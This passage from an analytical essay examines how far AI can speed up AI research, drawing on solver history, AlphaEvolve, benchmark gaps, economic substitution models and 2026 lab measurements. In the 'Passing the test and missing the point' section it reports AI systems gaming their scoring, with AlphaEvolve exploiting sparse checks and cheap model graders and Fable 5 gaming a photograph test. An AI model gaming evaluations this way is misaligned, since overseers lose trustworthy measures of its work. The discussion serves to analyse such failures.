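Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones. SAT solvers show that rankings can change with computing power. Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19 finished in that order on a 1999 computer and in the opposite order on a 2019 one, although the margins on the newer machine were small. Someone testing only on the older machine would have picked Glucose, which did worst of the three on the newer one. Similarly, pretraining on ordinary text helped the larger version of the neural network GPT-f almost twice as much as the smaller one, so an experiment on the small model alone would have missed almost half of the benefit. AlphaEvolve's early tests, which use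 little compute, can likewise eliminate changes that help only at scale.

There is hardly any way to check whether a research question is worth choosing. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that machines can already do the individual steps of science and that the remaining problem is to combine them. He thinks people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. An October 2025 run of AlphaEvolve fits his view. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for arrangements of a deck of cards that make a certain quantity large. When they studied the winning program, they noticed that it was building huge higher-dimensional cubes inside a structure that people had studied for decades. The evaluator gave no points for the cubes, so it took people who knew the field to recognize that they mattered.

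In September 2026 Anthropic still judged its newest model to be well below its own researchers and engineers.

### Passing the test and missing the point

An agent that searches hard for a high score will also find mistakes in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this often enough to name it the "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function must be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks only the points 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. Then cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Some set-ups also included cheap language models, and AlphaEvolve exploited their errors.

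In the photograph test, Fable 5 was the best model at both doing the task and gaming it, perhaps because both come from searching harder for anything that raises the score.

A statement in formal mathematics can fail to express what people meant, but a few experts can read it and settle the matter. A research score is harder to protect against loopholes. Each stronger agent may find one that the previous agent missed, so somebody has to examine the scoring again for each new agent.

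### FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index

GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, scored only 20.8% on a test made of real freelance jobs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score on that test in November 2026 was Fable 5.2's 41.3%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name in October 2025, which tests AI on freelance projects such as jewellery designs, animated advertisements and floor plans. The test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

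Attempts to replace human judges with a program have failed so far. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on four earlier models. It ranked newer models in nearly the right order but was far too generous to them. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which today's agents do badly. An automatic referee for AI research could fail in the same way, since it would have to rerun experiments and read code about as well as the agent it was judging.

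The gap between the two scores supports the idea that AI does best where a machine can check the answer, but the tests differ in other ways too. The freelance projects require agents to work with images, sound and professional software. AI companies have also worked especially hard on mathematics, perhaps because it is easy to check. Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the models did no worse on projects that took the professionals longer.

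The best score on the index rose quickly, from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. A fair way to compare this with FrontierMath is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds doubled about 4.8 times in 13 months on the index's freelance projects, and about 9.6 times in 14 months on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the score went from about 5% to 97.6%. By this measure, open-ended work advanced about half as fast as exact work. If the odds on the index kept doubling at the same rate, the best score would reach 90% around September 2027.

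Part of the rise comes from giving agents more time, better tools and more feedback. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours per project, a full desktop with professional software, and a second agent that criticised the work until the first one had fixed it. The projects are also easier to hand over than most work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. Research projects rarely come with a client's brief and a finished example for comparison.

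### Is AI research more like mathematics than it looks?

The best argument that AI research can be checked like mathematics starts with a model's pretraining loss, a single number that a company can measure very precisely on billions of words the model hasn't seen. By comparison, the 41.3% score on the Remote Labor Index has a standard error of about three points because it covers only 240 projects. Code can also be tested by running it, which gives a nearly exact check on the large amount of AI research that tries to get the same result with less computing, as the work on the Gemini kernel did.

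The loss even has an advantage over a kernel, because it measures partial progress. A kernel rejects a proof that is almost right just as it rejects nonsense. When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for cylinders that all touch each other, they found that a graded score based on the distances between the cylinders guided the search better and faster than a count of how many touched.

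The best argument on the other side is that cheap checks don't show whether a method will improve the next large model, which is what researchers want to know. Unlike a proof, an experiment covers only one model, one dataset and one size, so the only direct check is to train the large model. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from its language models, and no company can afford a large training run to test each one. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee that a model will be more honest or more useful.

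Both arguments are right about part of the work. Making existing methods more efficient resembles mathematics a good deal, but deciding what to try next hardly does. Most of the disagreement is about the work in between, the search for methods that produce better models. How well this search can be checked depends on how often the method that works best on small models also works best on large ones. If it nearly always does, agents can test thousands of ideas with small training runs. If it often doesn't, they will produce ideas much faster than anyone can test them. Companies that have trained models of many sizes could use their own records to measure how often small-model results hold for large models.

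## What the record implies for the speed of AI research

Axiom's agents formalised mathematics more than 5,000 times as fast per page as Gonthier's team, but mathematics as a whole hasn't sped up by that much. How much a speed-up helps a project depends on how much of the work it covers.

Suppose a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes

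1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take an AI project that lasts 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 writing code and analysing results and 40 waiting for training runs. If agents do the 60 days of work 100 times faster, it takes 0.6 days. The project takes 40.6 days, so it goes about 2.5 times as fast. If agents can take over 90 of the 100 days, the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9.2 times as fast.

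Faster agents hardly help beyond this point. With p = 0.6, agents that worked 5,000 times as fast would raise the overall gain only from 2.46 to 2.50. The history of automated mathematics provides plenty of evidence about *s*, but the pace of AI research depends mostly on *p*, which depends on how many research jobs can be checked quickly and reliably.

### How far labour can replace computing

The formula assumes that researchers go on doing the same things in the same proportions, but they would probably adapt. If careful thought became almost free, they could look for bugs in every experiment before running it and study each result more closely, so the same chips would teach them more. Economists describe this kind of adjustment with a formula that has two inputs:

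Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *Y* is the pace of research. All three are set to 1 today. The weight *a* reflects how much computing matters at today's mix of the two inputs, and *r* reflects how easily one input can replace the other.

Set *a* to 0.5, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without limit. If *r* is negative, L^r shrinks to zero, and the pace can't exceed 0.5^(1/r). This ceiling is 2 times today's pace for r = −1 and 16 times for r = −0.25. With r = −1, the formula is the same as the earlier one with half of the work speeding up. If *r* is zero or more, there is no ceiling. (At exactly zero, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

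| r | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Labour needed to go twice as fast | Labour needed to go ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 5.8 times today's | No amount is enough |
| −0.25 | 16 times | 4.6 times | About 4,100 times |
| 0 | None | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | None | 3.3 times | 28 times |

Two people can therefore agree on everything AI will be able to do and still disagree widely about the pace of research. Someone who thinks *r* is −1 expects the pace to double at most, while someone who thinks *r* is 0 expects no limit. Observation can't easily settle the disagreement, because doubling the pace takes three to six times as much labour for any *r* between −0.5 and 0.5. Predictions for these values differ widely only at much larger speed-ups, which nobody has seen yet.

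The ceiling also depends on the weight *a*. If computing already counts for 80% rather than half, the ceiling for r = −0.25 falls from 16 to about 2.4.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*), which is 1 when *r* is 0 and close to 0 when neither input can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so there is no ceiling. Their other model accounts for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments on the largest AI models. In that model, σ is about 0, so extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing grows with it. Whitfill and Wu say they had limited data on research computing and wages, and they plan randomised trials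 to get a better estimate.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought quotes an argument by Epoch AI, which cites a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing. That gives a ceiling of about 5. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Forethought thinks *r* is probably closer to zero, and for *r* = −0.2 it puts the ceiling at about 30. Factories may be a poor guide to research, but results from SAT solvers also suggest that the two inputs depend on each other, since about half of the gain in the Time Leap Challenge appeared only when both solvers and machines improved.

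A related worry is that some methods only work well at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026), of Forethought, gives an invented example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs would never discover the main benefit. Davidson concludes that this slows progress only a little, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, over which training runs don't grow much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

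*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible bottlenecks besides computing for experiments: computing to run the AI researchers, computing to train the next model, and human labour for whatever parts of research AI can't do.

### Three readings of the mathematical record

Forethought's work on a software intelligence explosion is the most developed case for rapid, self-reinforcing progress. In such an explosion, AI improves AI software, the better AI does more research, and progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds chips. A large one-time gain is not enough for this, because each improvement must speed up research by more than the effort needed for the next one grows. Suppose each improvement in models takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If each improvement makes research three times as fast, each takes two-thirds as long as the last.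 If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, each takes a third longer than the last, and progress slows.

The neural provers best fit the idea of a feedback loop, because Meta's prover improved greatly by retraining on its own proofs. But a kernel could check every proof with very little computation, and the largest gains were on identities that the prover had practised on. The jump from olympiad medals to a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later is good evidence that AI can move quickly to much harder problems. It is weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because the models got better at mathematics mostly through bigger and better general training, not because earlier proofs helped to build them.

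The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, a view they call "AI as Normal Technology". In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a long causal chain separates better AI from its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They intend this to hold even if AI improves itself. Research inside an AI company could therefore be very fast without contradicting them, and people who cite a laboratory's internal speed-up against them are mostly answering a different claim.

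Proof assistants are the best case in mathematics for the view that adoption is slow. They worked from the start, but half a century later most mathematicians still didn't use them. AI research differs in an important way, because the company that develops a tool also employs the people who need it and benefits from their using it, so there is little delay between development and use. Agents also supply the expert labour that proof assistants lacked.

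A third possibility is that progress will be uneven, with faster gains on tasks a machine can check. No established camp holds this view, but Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, comes close in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). He warns that much of the evidence for faster AI research involves tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. The gap between results on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index supports this reading, as does a result in *Notes*, a collection of short studies by the evaluation group METR. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes by recent agents that passed one benchmark's tests.

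The olympiad results of July 2025 fit the uneven reading poorly. General models writing in ordinary language reached gold before formal provers did, even though the provers had a perfect way to check their work. A skill that a model learns where answers are easy to check can evidently help it elsewhere, so the divide between checkable and uncheckable work may not last long.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

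Of the AI labs, Anthropic has published the most about its own pace. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

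The company's figures on code are higher but less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled what individual researchers could do. In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this than before because its tests were saturating.

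METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and other reasonable choices of method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

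METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Readers can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

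Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that companies improve models by adding training compute as well as by improving software. For capabilities to improve twice as fast, software alone has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to better software. If computing and labour matter equally and r = 0, labour has to grow by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra estimates that labour has to grow about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

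Her estimate depends on *r*. With r = −0.5, making software improve three times as fast would have taken about 42 times as much labour, rather than nine times as much. The staff's reports support a value nearer zero, but Anthropic has already found that several large gains its staff credited to a model didn't hold up.

Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), draws a narrower conclusion from the same evidence. Anthropic has sped up through extra labour while its computing kept growing at the old rate, so he thinks the strong bottleneck views he has heard from economists must be wrong. He still finds somewhat later bottlenecks plausible and calls an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. This agrees with the table, where a doubling rules out r = −1 but barely distinguishes −0.5 from 0. He also expects research to go two to three times as fast after full automation, even if the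 feedback loop is too weak to sustain the acceleration.

All of this assumes that AI caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same factor a year later, perhaps because that was when it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

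METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It disagrees about why the fast pace has lasted, but most of its evidence is redacted, so an outsider can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If only the other 12% became instantaneous, the speedup would be 1.14 times, which would be hard to notice. The latest model scored above the trend, but the company credited that to more computing and organisational investment.

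Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Things may have changed since the October report, or he may have been using the term loosely. His interview remark is weaker evidence than a company's measurements, but it makes that report a less reliable basis for expecting slow progress in 2027.

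OpenAI's loss record is the most striking evidence and probably the easiest to misread. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated a sevenfold acceleration by comparing the rate in a fast period with the rate in a very slow one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but the gains came from later stages of training. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The sevenfold figure therefore exaggerates how much the overall pace changed.

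The cause of the drop is also in doubt. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that the drop fits what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied a backlog of ordinary human research and computing power it couldn't use before, which would bend the curve sharply without any help from AI. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens partway through the record, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

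Pachocki published the record mainly to give companies a shared measure for agreeing on safety standards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the training stage responsible for much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

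The evidence currently fits the uneven reading best. The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but METR measured it on well-specified tasks, and Google DeepMind reported no acceleration. Rapid self-reinforcing progress is still possible, and the doubling makes it more likely than it looked a year ago, but nobody has shown that one speed-up has led to another. Little of this evidence bears on slow diffusion, because nearly all of it comes from inside AI companies.

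### What each reading predicts for 2027

People who expect rapid progress disagree about dates. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself, partly because METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. A simple model Kwa published in February, before most of the evidence above existed, predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

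The table lists predictions, based on the rapid and uneven readings, that a reader can check at the end of 2027. The thresholds are inferred from the arguments and are not published forecasts.

| Measure | Latest figure | Rapid, self-reinforcing progress | Uneven progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks, compared with before October 2025 | About 2 times | 4 times or more, and still rising | 2 to 3 times |
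| Yearly fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.156 | More than 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Over 90% | 50% to 80%, with people still choosing questions and judging large runs |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 90% by the summer | Below 90% all year |

The 90% in the third row comes from the first formula, because research can't go ten times as fast while people still do more than a tenth of the work at the old speed. A machine can measure loss almost exactly, so under the uneven reading loss should keep falling quickly, and only an even steeper fall would be evidence for rapid progress.

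Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-diffusion argument implies that most of the economy would look much the same at the end of 2027 even if all four numbers rose sharply, so it doesn't predict the values in these rows. Output per worker would still grow at about its usual 2% a year, and few occupations would be transformed. If that growth rate jumped to 5% or more soon after a jump in capabilities, it would be strong evidence against their argument.

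The sceptical explanations also lead to predictions. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow towards its old rate of 0.022 a year once the backlog runs out. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice the old one, because OpenAI's progress was also roughly steady after its own jump. Steady progress at double the old pace would also fit the uneven reading, so the first row can't distinguish that reading from nostalgebraist's explanation. A company could distinguish them by giving some research teams AI tools and others none, a trial that Whitfill and Wu hope to run.

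A slowdown could also be deliberate. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its improvement of models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Pachocki has proposed limits on loss that a company wouldn't cross until it could monitor its models well enough. If companies adopt such limits in 2027, the loss curve could flatten even without a bottleneck. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would also need safeguards, and Lorica notes that companies might respond by doing more reinforcement learning, so capabilities could keep rising even if the loss stopped falling. Anyone checking the table should therefore first find out whether a company has announced that it is holding back.
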